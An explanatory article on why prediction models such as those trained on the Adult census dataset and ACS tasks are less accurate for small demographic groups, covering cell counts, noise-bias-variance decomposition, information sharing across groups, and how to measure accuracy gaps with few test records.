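# Predicting for small demographic groups: sharing information across groups and the accuracy gap

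## Which groups are small in census-style data?

Prediction for small demographic groups is the problem of estimating something about a person, such as income or schooling, from data that include few people of the same race, sex or family situation. The standard example is Adult, an extract from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. Its training portion has records for 32,561 people, including 19,174 White men and 119 American Indian women. A model fitted to the whole file will mostly reflect White men, while a model fitted to American Indian women alone would be based on only 119 people. Most methods that statisticians have proposed for this problem borrow information from the larger groups.

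### What a prediction model is

A prediction model is a rule that estimates an unknown fact about a person from known ones. The known facts, such as age, hours worked and occupation, are the model's features, and the unknown fact is the outcome. A linear model multiplies each feature by a number, called its coefficient, and adds up the products. If a model of yearly earnings has a coefficient of 400 on age, it estimates that a person earns $4,000 more than someone ten years younger who is otherwise identical. Fitting, or training, the model means choosing the coefficients that make its estimates as close as possible to the known outcomes in a set of records, called the training data.

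The coefficients need not be the same for everybody. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Multi-dimensional domain generalization with low-rank structures*, write the expected outcome y of a person with features x₁ to xₚ in group g as

E[y | x, g] = x₁β₁⁽ᵍ⁾ + x₂β₂⁽ᵍ⁾ + … + xₚβₚ⁽ᵍ⁾

where β⁽ᵍ⁾ is the list of coefficients for that group. A year of age may go with one rise in the outcome for White men and another for American Indian women. If the lists were identical across groups, one fit to everyone's records would serve everyone, and the size of any single group would hardly matter. The trouble starts when they differ and a group has too few members to pin down its own list.

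A model can match its training records closely and still predict poorly for new people, so researchers hold back some records as test data and judge the model on those. The Adult dataset comes split into 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records. For a yes-or-no outcome, the error is the share of test people the model gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right. For a numerical outcome, the usual error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value. The accuracy gap is the difference in error between a group and a comparison group, usually the largest one.

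### The Adult data, cell by cell

Barry Becker of Silicon Graphics extracted the records, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public library of practice data sets. The repository's page, *Adult* (1996), lists 48,842 records with 14 features. Becker kept only people older than 16 who had an income above $100 and worked at least an hour a week, so the file covers people with paid work, not the whole adult population. The usual task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year.

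Li and Zhang counted the training records in 10 subgroups, or cells, defined by race and gender, and in 15 defined by race and marital status. The table shows both sets of counts, with totals added. The race labels are lightly expanded from those in the Adult dataset, and "Other" covers everyone outside the four named races.

| | White | Black | Asian or Pacific Islander | American Indian or Eskimo | Other |
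|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19,174 | 1,569 | 693 | 192 | 162 |
| Women | 8,642 | 1,555 | 346 | 119 | 109 |
| Never married | 8,757 | 1,346 | 372 | 103 | 105 |
| Married | 13,723 | 900 | 549 | 125 | 120 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed | 5,336 | 878 | 118 | 83 | 46 |
| Everyone | 27,816 | 3,124 | 1,039 | 311 | 271 |

White men outnumber American Indian women 161 to 1 (19,174 to 119), a ratio Li and Zhang loosely put at about 200. The smallest group by race and gender is the 109 women of "Other" race, whom White men outnumber 176 to 1. Splitting by race and marital status gives a wider range, from 13,723 married White people to 46 divorced, separated or widowed people of "Other" race, a ratio of 298 to 1.

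Some racial groups are small overall, and others can be small when divided by traits such as sex or marital status. The file includes more than a thousand Asian and Pacific Islander people, perhaps enough for a modest model, but only 118 of them are divorced, separated or widowed. That is one fewer than the number of American Indian women. The file includes 3,124 Black people, but no Black cell in the table reaches 1,600.

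Each added trait multiplies the number of cells, but the number of people stays the same. Race, gender and the three marital groups together make 30 cells. If American Indian women were divorced, separated or widowed as often as American Indians in general (83 in 311), about 32 of the 119 would be in that cell. The true figure will be different, because marital status is not spread evenly across men and women. Adult's original coding is finer, with seven marital categories and 16 levels of education. Crossed with race and gender, these make 1,120 cells, or 29 records per cell on average. The 119 American Indian women would be divided among 112 of these cells.

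Fitting a model requires an estimate for every coefficient, but not for every cell. Li and Zhang used the Adult dataset to predict education instead of income, and had 79 features after converting categories such as occupation into yes-or-no columns. A separate model for American Indian women would have to estimate 79 coefficients from 119 people.

### What is wrong with Adult, and what could replace it

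In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that had used the Adult file, and found that nobody had documented exactly where it came from. They matched its rows against the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, and traced it to the survey's 1994 annual supplement on income. Their rebuilt version has 49,531 rows and, unlike the original, gives each person's actual income.

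Ding and colleagues used actual incomes to test the $50,000 threshold, which they consider the Adult dataset's most serious flaw. Median income in 1994 was $26,000. The threshold sat at the 76th percentile of individual income nationally, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so a rule that predicts "below $50,000" for everyone would be right about that percentage of the time in each case. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model adapted to yes-or-no outcomes, which was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. The model is more accurate for these two disadvantaged groups than overall, but it improves on the constant prediction by only three or four points for each of them, compared with about nine points overall.

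The $50,000 line also leaves very few people above it in small groups. At the rate for women in general, about 13 of the 119 American Indian women would earn more than $50,000, and a model would have to learn from those 13 what distinguishes a high earner in that group. Ding and colleagues moved the line between $6,000 and $70,000 and found that at high thresholds, the scarcity of high earners made the confidence intervals so wide that they could hardly compare methods. They also tested three methods for equalising the share of "above" predictions between men and women. These methods lost much more accuracy with the line near $25,000 than near $50,000, so a method that loses little accuracy on Adult may lose much more elsewhere.

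As a replacement, they built five tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year and which they must answer by law. Researchers use its public file of individual records, which holds about two-thirds of the responses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021). The table gives the national version of each task for 2018. "Constant answer" is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, and the last column is the accuracy of boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

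| Task | What to predict | For whom | Records | Constant answer | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 | 1,599,229 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,127,446 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago | Ages 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Employed | Ages 16 to 90 | 2,320,013 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
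| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Employed, over 16 | 1,428,642 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The tasks differ a good deal in how much a model can learn. On ACSMobility, the trees are two percentage points more accurate than always giving the same answer, so a gap between groups may have little to do with the amount of data. ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 cutoff so that it can replace Adult, but by 2018 that cutoff was much nearer the middle of the income range. Ding and colleagues also supply versions with other cutoffs.

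ACSIncome has about 33 times as many records as all of Adult. American Indians and Alaska Natives made up 1.1% of the population aged 16 and over in 2018, according to Allard (2019) of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that share, they would supply roughly 17,000 of the records. This is ample for many purposes, but dividing the data can leave few records in each part. Ding and colleagues also offer every task state by state, which is useful because separate state models raised national accuracy on ACSIncome from 81.7% to 82.8%. An average state has about 31,000 income records, roughly the size of Adult. At the national share, about 345 of them would belong to American Indians and Alaska Natives, and perhaps half of those to women. The actual counts vary widely, because Native people live mostly in certain states.

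### Why surveys reach few people in small groups

Adult's 311 American Indian records are 1% of the file, close to Allard's figure of 1.1% for the population. The group is small in the data because it is small in the population. A survey that gives every adult the same chance of selection will, on average, reproduce the population's proportions.

Interviewing more members of a small group costs money because pollsters have to screen many people to find them. The Pew Research Center's *When surveying small populations, some approaches are more inclusive than others* explains that a pollster has to screen about 100 randomly chosen people to interview 50 members of a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 1%, screening 100 people may find one member, so 50 interviews would take about 5,000 screenings, and more once refusals are counted.

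The alternative is to give members of the small group a higher chance of selection and then correct for it with survey weights. A respondent's weight is the number of people in the population that they represent. The Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* gives an example. An ordinary Pew survey reached 291 Hispanic respondents out of 2,254. In the next one, Pew deliberately reached 543 out of 2,245, or 24% of the sample, when Hispanic people were 15% of the population. To make the full sample match the population, each Hispanic respondent must count as about 0.62 of a person and everyone else as about 1.12. Estimates for Hispanic people still use all 543 interviews.

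Each record in Adult has a weight. The Census Bureau set the weights so that weighted totals agree with independent population figures for each state, for Hispanic origin by age and sex, and for race by age and sex, cycling through the three sets of figures six times. If each person has an error eᵢ and a weight wᵢ, the weighted error Σwᵢeᵢ / Σwᵢ estimates a model's error in the population, while the unweighted average describes only the people in the file. Li and Zhang used the weights in both training and testing, but Ding and colleagues left them out of their work on Adult, so error figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

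Weights change how many people a sample of 119 women represents, but they don't add information, because the sample still has only 119 women. Weights that balance the whole sample also don't guarantee that each subgroup is balanced. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* gives an example from the CES, a very large American election survey, in which 13.5% of the crime victims sampled were Black, compared with 26% in the FBI's figures.

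Government statisticians face the same shortage in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the survey behind Adult. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not routinely tabulate detailed figures for American Indians and Alaska Natives, because their sample is small. The Minneapolis Fed's *Native American Labor Market Dashboard* averages CPS data over several months or a whole year. For state-level figures, the Bureau pooled five years of American Community Survey records, from 2018 to 2022. Pooling enlarges the sample but makes the figures less timely, and a five-year average can hide a bad year.

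Some groups are small partly because of how they are defined. Most Native people tick more than one race on government forms, and statisticians then count them under "two or more races" and not as American Indian. In Marketplace's *Why federal government data under represent Native Americans* (2023), Robert Maxim of the Brookings Institution said this excludes perhaps 70% of Native people and called the result "a really artificially small sample". The ACS tasks have the same problem. Their race field has nine codes, including one for two or more races, and splits the remaining American Indians and Alaska Natives across three others, so a researcher who uses the codes separately will find smaller groups than one who combines those three.

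Public census data may soon include less detail about small groups. On June 4, 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, barred the bureau from "noise infusion", or altering data slightly to protect respondents' privacy. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (Association of Public Data Users, 2026) notes that the order leaves two methods, coarsening the data and suppressing them. Either would affect small cells most, because people in them are easiest to identify. The order's stated aim is accuracy, and critics of noise argue that it makes estimates unusable. But noise is often the only way to release individual ACS records, according to *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026). On August 4 the bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year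 ACS estimates. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested the delay in a letter a month later. The bureau has also proposed dropping the race questions from the ten-yearly census to raise response rates, as *What removing questions about race from the U.S. Census means* (Hughes, 2026) reported. That would remove a main source of the population figures by race on which survey weights depend.

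### Who relies on such predictions

Adult is a practice dataset, but it matters because organisations that decide on loans and benefits hold similar records. Ding and colleagues point out that many consequential uses of prediction and risk assessment rely on administrative records in table form, and their own tasks resemble real ones. A lender might estimate the income of an applicant who has no payslips, and a health agency might look for people who probably qualify for public insurance but have not enrolled. If the lender's estimate is too low, a creditworthy applicant loses the loan, and if it is too high, the applicant may take on a debt that is hard to repay. People the agency's model misses will not get a letter about enrolling. A lender or agency that checks only its overall error rate would not notice if these mistakes were concentrated in a group that makes up 0.4% of its records,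 the share of American Indian women in Adult.

Ding and colleagues cite an example from outside census data. Researchers found that commercial face-recognition systems were much less accurate for dark-skinned women than for others, and IBM then rebuilt its system on a more diverse set of images. Labour statistics provide another example. Unemployment among American Indians and Alaska Natives reached 28.6% in April 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS now publishing monthly data for American Indians and Alaska Natives*. At the time the bureau published only annual figures for the group, so officials planning relief that spring had no official monthly rate.

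## Why are predictions worse for small groups?

Predictions for a small group can be poor for three reasons. The recorded features may be only loosely related to the outcome for its members, the model may have the wrong form to capture that relationship, or the data may include too few members to fit the model well. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, call these noise, bias and variance. Only variance comes directly from having few records, and it is the only one that more records of the same kind will reliably reduce.

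### Noise, bias and variance

Two people of the same age, with the same occupation and working hours, can have very different earnings, perhaps because one's employer pays more. A model based only on age, occupation and hours will give both the same estimate. Under squared error, the best possible estimate is the average earnings of everyone in the group with those features, and the error that remains is called noise.

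Chen and colleagues define bias and variance by imagining that we draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and fit the same kind of model to each. Bias is the squared difference between the models' average estimate for a person and the best possible estimate. Variance is the average squared difference between each model's estimate and that average.

A pooled model is biased for a small group if the group's true coefficients differ from everyone else's. Suppose each year of age goes with $400 more in earnings for White men and $300 more for American Indian women. Adult has so many more White men that a pooled model's age coefficient will be close to $400. For an American Indian woman ten years older than her group's average, the estimate will be about $1,000 too high, even if the model is right in every other respect. A larger sample of the same population would not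 fix this error.

Chen and colleagues prove that a group's average error is the sum of its noise N, bias B and variance V. For groups 0 and 1, the accuracy gap is therefore

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The same kind of sum holds for yes-or-no outcomes, with two adjustments. Variance is subtracted for people whose usual prediction is wrong, because a model that changes from sample to sample will sometimes predict their outcomes correctly by luck. Noise gets less weight where predictions are unstable.

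Collecting more records reduces variance. Reducing bias requires a different model, such as one with a separate age coefficient for the small group, but that coefficient would have high variance because it would be estimated from few people. The only way to reduce noise is to record something new about each person. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they predicted deaths in intensive care from the text of clinical notes. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients of "Other" ethnicity. They estimated that more notes would not reduce this error, and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories.

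The paper's Proposition 1 shows that if two groups have different amounts of noise, no model can have the same expected error for both unless someone records additional information or the model has more bias or variance than the best possible one. The best possible model has no bias or variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise, and closing that gap requires differences in bias and variance that cancel it. If noise alone produces 10% errors in one group and 15% in another, equalising the error rates without new information means making the predictions for the first group worse. Chen and colleagues think this is worth considering only when a model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything more.

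### What too few records cost

For a linear model, variance has an exact formula. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, studies ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the training records. Suppose that the true relationship is linear, that the noise has the same size σ² for everyone, and that the p features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. The expected squared error for a new person from a model fitted to n records is then

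σ² + σ²p/(n − p − 1)

The second part is the variance. When n is large, it is close to σ²p/n, so each extra coefficient adds about σ²/n, the expected squared error of a simple average of n records. When n is not much larger than p, some combinations of features barely vary in the sample. The data then give poor estimates of their effects, and the error grows much faster as n shrinks.

The table gives the variance from the formula, as a multiple of σ², for separate models fitted to some of the groups in Adult. The models have either 20 features or 79, the number Li and Zhang used.

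| Group | Records | 20 features | 79 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19,174 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Black women | 1,555 | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander women | 346 | 0.062 | 0.30 |
| American Indian women | 119 | 0.20 | 2.03 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed, "Other" race | 46 | 0.80 | no unique fit |

With 20 features, a model for American Indian women has an error 20% above the noise, compared with 0.1% for White men. With 79 features, the error for American Indian women is three times the noise, and a model for the 46 people in the last row has more coefficients than records, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Each new record also reduces the error by less than the one before. In the 20-feature model, reducing the variance from 20% to 5% of the noise would take data on about 420 American Indian women, and reducing it to 1% would take about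 2,020.

The variance on real data is unlikely to be lower than the formula gives. Mourtada proves that for any distribution of the features, the worst-case variance of any method is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1), which is still 0.20σ² for 119 people and 20 features. If nothing is known about the coefficients in advance, no method has a better worst case than least squares. A method that beats least squares for a small group must therefore start with some knowledge of the coefficients, and the larger groups are the obvious source.

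Census features can lead to much larger errors than Gaussian ones because many of them are yes-or-no columns. If 1% of American Indian women work in some occupation, a sample of 119 has about a 30% chance of including none of them. That occupation's coefficient then can't be estimated from the sample, and the error for women who work in it can be arbitrarily large. Mourtada shows that the worst-case expected error for such features is infinite. In a sample of 19,174 White men, the chance of missing an occupation held by 1% of them is practically zero.

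A gap of zero doesn't prove that a group has enough records. Suppose the noise were 0.8σ² for American Indian women and σ² for White men. With 20 features, the total error would be 0.96σ² for the women and 1.00σ² for the men. The model would predict slightly better for the women, even though the shortage of data had raised their error by a fifth.

### How much do other groups' records count?

The formula for least squares applies to a separate model, which uses no records from outside the group. In a pooled model, the other groups' records help too. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a scaling law for this, an approximate formula for how a group's error falls as the data grow:

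error for group g ≈ σ_g²·n_g^(−p) + τ_g²·n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the number from all groups together. σ_g² and τ_g² now stand for constants for the group, and p and q now stand for powers that set how fast the error falls as records are added. Doubling the records halves a term with a power of 1, but halving a term with a power of 0.5 takes four times as many records.

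The own-group term, σ_g²·n_g^(−p), is the error that only the group's own records can reduce, such as error in a coefficient that applies only to that group. The total-size term, τ_g²·n^(−q), is the error that records from any group can reduce. The floor, δ_g, is the noise and bias that remain however much data there is. Chen and colleagues had used a simpler version without the total-size term, which accounts for borrowing information across groups.

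At one extreme, each group has its own model, so records from other groups are useless and τ_g is zero. At the other, group membership has no bearing on the outcome and the model correctly ignores it, so records from all groups are equally useful and σ_g is zero.

Rolf and colleagues also work out a case in between, a linear model in which two groups have the same coefficients but different intercepts, or starting levels. A year of age raises earnings by the same amount in both groups, but one group earns less at every age. Writing σ² for noise again and d for the number of features, the expected squared error for group g is approximately

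σ²(1 + 1/n_g + d/n)

The 1/n_g term is the variance from estimating the group's intercept, which only the group's own members can inform. The d/n term is the variance from estimating the shared coefficients using everybody. If American Indian women differed from everyone else in Adult only in their intercept, the variance of a 20-feature model would be about 0.0084σ² for the intercept plus 0.0006σ² for the coefficients. The total, 0.009σ², is less than a twentieth of the 0.20σ² for a separate model. This reduction is the simplest argument for sharing information, and it depends entirely on the coefficients being the same across groups. If they differ, the pooled model has a bias that becomes part of the floor.

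The law also can't account for records that make predictions worse, because any new record reduces its total-size term, whichever group the record comes from. Rolf and colleagues found such records in a collection of skin-lesion images from several medical studies. The largest study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its lesions were benign. When they left that study out, the model's score for ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect.

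### What happened when the mix of men and women changed

Rolf and colleagues tested the law on five datasets, including Adult, which they divided by sex. They fixed the total at 10,771 records, the number of women in the training data, varied the share of women from 0% to 100%, and fitted a random forest for each share. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a random part of the data. They left out the features for sex, husband and wife, and tested every forest on Adult's test data, giving men and women equal weight in the overall error. The overall error changed little across the middle range of shares, but the separate errors for men and women could vary considerably.

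They then varied the total as well, which gave 124 combinations of group sizes, and fitted the law to the errors from ten runs of each. They concluded that on Adult, the total number of records influenced a group's error more than the number from the group itself, as long as the group had at least 50. Under their published constants, when the data grow from 200 records to 10,771, half of them women in both cases, the total-size term for women falls by 1.7 percentage points and the own-group term by only 0.5. By then, the total-size term is just 0.2 points, so it can't fall much further.

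These estimates are fragile. Rolf and colleagues also fitted the model with the features for sex, husband and wife added back. The table compares the two fits for women, given 10,771 records, half of them women. The figures are percentages, calculated by using the published constants directly as the multipliers in the formula. Squaring the constants first would put women's error at about 0.6% in the fit without the three features, which is not credible.

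| Part of women's error | Without the three features | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Own-group term | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Total-size term | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Floor | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Total | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The two fits give about the same error, close to the 7.3% that Ding and colleagues' logistic regression made for women, but completely different explanations of where it comes from. In the fit without the three features, the power on the own-group term is 0.018, so doubling the number of women would cut that term by only about 1%, and in practice it acts as a floor. The estimated floor of zero has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading too much into the constants, which also shifted with the minimum group size and the choice of subsamples. The law describes errors well within the range of the data, but it is a poor guide to what unlimited data would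 achieve, which is what someone deciding whether to collect more would want to know.

Another limitation is that women are a large group in Adult. At the lowest share above zero, 1%, the training data included about 108 women, close to the number of American Indian women in the file. But the law uses a single constant for all outsiders, and an experiment on men and women doesn't show how useful White men's records are for predictions about American Indian women.

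Reweighting means counting errors on an underrepresented group more heavily in training. Rolf and colleagues weighted each record by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the training data. This changed little on the Adult dataset and made predictions worse on a set of book reviews. On two image datasets, reweighting and group DRO, a method that trains for the worst-predicted group, helped most when one group's share was close to zero. The benefit shrank as the mix became more balanced.

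They also prove a result that favors improving the mix of records over reweighting them. Suppose 1% of 10,000 records come from a small group. To count both groups equally, each record from the small group needs a weight of 50, and each of the others a weight of about 0.5. If errors are equally variable in the two groups, the weighted average is only as precise as an unweighted average of 396 records split evenly between them. Weighting balances the groups, but the estimate for the small group still depends on 100 people.

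Work on other kinds of data confirms that a larger share doesn't always help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained image and text models and trained them further on a fixed number of records, varying a group's share from 0% to 100%. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether all or none of the additional images came from them. For skin lesions, a model that got no further images from one source was almost 10% less accurate on that source. The initial training used a random part of each dataset, so it probably included every group, which may partly explain why a group's share sometimes made little difference later. The researchers attribute the differences in the effect of share to how distinctly a model's internal representation separates the groups. They tried fitting power laws like those of Rolf and colleagues,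 found them unstable too, and used straight lines instead.

A separate team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reached a theoretical result in the same direction in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*. They analysed a simple neural network with one hidden layer, trained on a mixture of groups whose features follow bell-shaped distributions. Other things being equal, increasing a group's share of the mixture reduces its error if its features vary less than those of every other group, and increases its error if they vary more than those of every other group.

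### Gaps that remain with unlimited data

If the features in Adult were useless, the best rule would be to predict "below $50,000" for everyone. It would be wrong for the 30% of men and 10.9% of women in the test data who earn more. These shares are the groups' base rates, and the closer a base rate is to 50%, the more errors the best single prediction for the whole group makes. Useful features reduce the error for both groups, but it remains higher for men. Rolf and colleagues' fits put the floor for men's error at 16%, with or without the features that reveal sex, while women's total error is 6.9%. Men are predicted less accurately even though they make up two-thirds of the records, and Chen and colleagues found the same in their study of Adult.

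A model's errors can also differ between groups with nearly equal base rates. In the intensive-care data, 10.9% of Black patients and 10.3% of Hispanic patients died in hospital, but the model's errors for the two groups were very different. Group size does not explain the difference either, because the model was most accurate for the 832 Hispanic patients, although the data included 2,327 Black patients and 18,377 White patients. The remaining possibilities are that the notes were more informative about some groups than others, or that the model suited some groups better.

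Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, find that even the best possible model is not guaranteed to perform equally well for every group, however large and representative the dataset. This holds whether groups differ in their features, their base rates, the relationship between features and outcome, or some combination of these. Whether error rates are equal across groups is therefore only weak evidence of whether a model was built well and trained on enough data.

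They tested this on two of Ding and colleagues' tasks, ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. To see how much of a gap came from differences in features, they reweighted the whole population to match one group's features, then compared the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. On ACSIncome, differences in features explained much of the variation in performance, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions only slightly. On ACSPublicCoverage, differences in features generally did not explain the variation, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features evidently had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group, so a model without race would be biased for many of them.

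On ACSIncome, people in the "Other" group had a different actual rate of high income than everyone else with the same model score. Adding a column for race and ethnicity did not correct this, but fitting a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may have caused the difference. If so, the pooled model had enough information about the group but mostly fitted the others. Their reweighting check cannot distinguish a group that is hard to predict from one that the model fits badly.

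In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) similarly separate inequality inherent in the data from inequality caused by choices in building the model. They calculate the best accuracy any model could achieve under a fairness requirement if the data distribution were known perfectly, and attribute any shortfall from that limit to the model. On standard tabular datasets, the best existing methods already removed most of this shortfall, but considerable room for improvement remained when the data had missing values.

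### Cutting the large group down to size

The most direct way to find out how much of a gap comes from a shortage of records is to fit a model to equally few records from the large group. A researcher would draw 119 White men at random from the 19,174 in Adult, fit a model to them, measure its error on White men in the test data, and average the results over many draws. The researcher would then compare this average with the error of a model fitted to all the White men and the error of a model fitted to the 119 American Indian women.

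Suppose the model has 20 features and the noise for White men is σ². The error should be about 1.00σ² for the model fitted to all the White men and 1.20σ² for models fitted to only 119 of them. If the error for American Indian women is 1.50σ², the full gap is 0.50σ². The smaller sample accounts for 0.20σ² of it, and the remaining 0.30σ² must come from noise or bias. If the women's error were also 1.20σ², the smaller sample would account for the whole gap. The main advantage of this method is that it needs no new data.

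In a pooled model, removing White men changes both the balance between the groups and the total number of records, so the two effects are hard to separate. Rolf and colleagues avoided this by keeping the total fixed and replacing men with women one for one.

Chen and colleagues tried a version of the control on 13,244 book reviews, predicting the number of stars from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. A random forest had an average squared error of 0.358 for these and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The researchers then cut the reviews of books by men to 1,939, the number available for books by women, and increased the reviews of books by women from a tenth of that number to all 1,939. As the number rose, the error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men. On this evidence, the original gap came entirely from having too few reviews of books by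 women, and not from noise.

These results warrant caution, however. Chen and colleagues used linear regression for the control and a random forest for the original comparison, so the model changed along with the data. The linear regression's final error for women's books was also far below the forest's best error on the full dataset, which is surprising for a simpler model trained on fewer reviews. They also extrapolated the forest's errors to estimate the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data, and got 0.0011 for men's books and 0.0013 for women's. Those figures imply that a review's text determines its star rating almost exactly, which is hard to believe. Their experiment with artificial data, where the true floor was known, showed that floors are hard to estimate this way.

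If a gap remains when groups have equal sample sizes, fitting a second kind of model helps to separate noise from bias. Noise is the same for every model, so it cancels out when researchers compare two models' errors for the same group. Researchers can estimate each model's variance by repeatedly resampling the training data. Subtracting the difference in variance from the difference in squared error leaves the difference in bias. If a linear model and a random forest have very different bias for American Indian women but similar bias for White men, the choice of model explains part of the gap. If every model has about the same error once variance is removed, noise is the more likely explanation, although the models could all share the same bias.

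## How can accuracy be measured for a group of a hundred people?

The comparisons that separate noise, bias and variance all start from a model's error for the small group, which researchers have to estimate from few test records. A model that is right about 80 of 100 people has a measured accuracy of 80%, but it might be right about 75 or 86 of another 100 people from the same group.

### Sampling error

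Suppose a model's true accuracy for a group is a, and the test data include n of the group's members. The measured accuracy then has a standard error, roughly its typical distance from the true figure, of

√(a(1 − a)/n)

If a model's accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points when it is tested on 100 people and 5.9 points when it is tested on 46. Measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of true accuracy in about 95% of samples, so a measured 80% on 100 people is compatible with a true accuracy of about 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error requires testing four times as many people.

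Adult's test data are half the size of its training data, so each group should have about half as many test records as training records. The table shows what this means for a model that is 80% accurate in every group.

| Group | Training records | Expected test records | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19,174 | 9,587 | 0.4 | ±0.8 |
| Black women | 1,555 | 778 | 1.4 | ±2.8 |
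| Asian or Pacific Islander women | 346 | 173 | 3.0 | ±6.0 |
| American Indian women | 119 | 60 | 5.2 | ±10 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed, "Other" race | 46 | 23 | 8.3 | ±16 |

Many improvements are smaller than these margins. In a group of 100, a gain of two points means that the new model is right about two more people. Testing both models on the same people helps, because only the people on whom the models disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree about 10 people, and the new model is right about six and the old one about four. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 75% of the time. The split would have to be 9 to 1, a gain of eight points, to pass the usual 5% test. The 1.1-point gain from Ding and colleagues' separate state models is convincing with 1.6 million records, but in a group of 100 it would be about one person.

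The formula also assumes that the records are independent. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed a test of five commercial speech-recognition systems that used 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, the data supported an effect of the combination of race and gender beyond the separate effects of each, but the evidence for that extra effect disappeared when they first averaged each speaker's recordings. Records in the American Community Survey may not be independent either, because it samples households, and members of one family often have similar schooling and insurance.

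### Three quantities called "the gap"

Researchers use the word "gap" for at least three quantities. One is the difference in accuracy between a demographic group and a comparison group. Another is worst-group accuracy over demographic groups, the accuracy for whichever race, or combination of race and sex, the model predicts worst. Some papers report worst-group accuracy over trait-and-outcome groups, which combine a trait with the correct answer, such as Black people who earn more than $50,000.

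*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides 47,621 records from the Adult dataset into six groups by race (White, Black or other) and by whether income is above $50,000. Only 555 people, about 1%, are Black and earn more than $50,000.

Accuracy among high earners is low mainly because high incomes are rare. Suppose 100 people each have a 40% chance of earning more than $50,000, given all the information available to the model. The best prediction for each is "below", which would be correct for all of the roughly 60 low earners and wrong for all of the roughly 40 high earners. In Konti and colleagues' data, 12% of Black people earn more than $50,000, so even the best possible model may miss many of those high earners. A model also can't use these income groups to make predictions, because assigning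 someone to one requires knowing their income.

With ordinary training, Konti and colleagues' neural network was 8% accurate in its worst trait-and-outcome group and averaged 55% across the six groups, counting each equally. A rule that always answers "below" would score 0% and 50% on these two measures, so the network identified few high earners. Konti and colleagues had also made education levels equally common in the training data but not in the test data, which probably lowered the network's accuracy. By contrast, Ding and colleagues' logistic regression was 91.4% accurate for Black people as a whole.

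The next table shows how the three measures can diverge, using Konti and colleagues' counts and invented success rates that are the same for every race. The last column represents the same model as the middle one, but with a lower cutoff, so it predicts "above" more often.

| | Always "below" | Usual cutoff | Lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High earners predicted correctly | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Low earners predicted correctly | 100% | 92% | 80% |
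| Accuracy for White people | 74.3% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy for Black people | 87.8% | 88.1% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy for other races | 78.2% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Accuracy gap, Black and White people | 13.5 points | 4.3 points | 0 points |
| Worst demographic group | 74.3% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Worst trait-and-outcome group | 0% | 60% | 80% |

Lowering the cutoff closes the accuracy gap and raises accuracy in the worst trait-and-outcome group by 20 points. Accuracy in the worst demographic group falls by almost four points, and accuracy for Black people falls by eight. All of these figures change without the model gaining any new information about anyone. Conversely, a new feature that improved predictions only for Black low earners would widen the accuracy gap and leave both worst-group figures unchanged.

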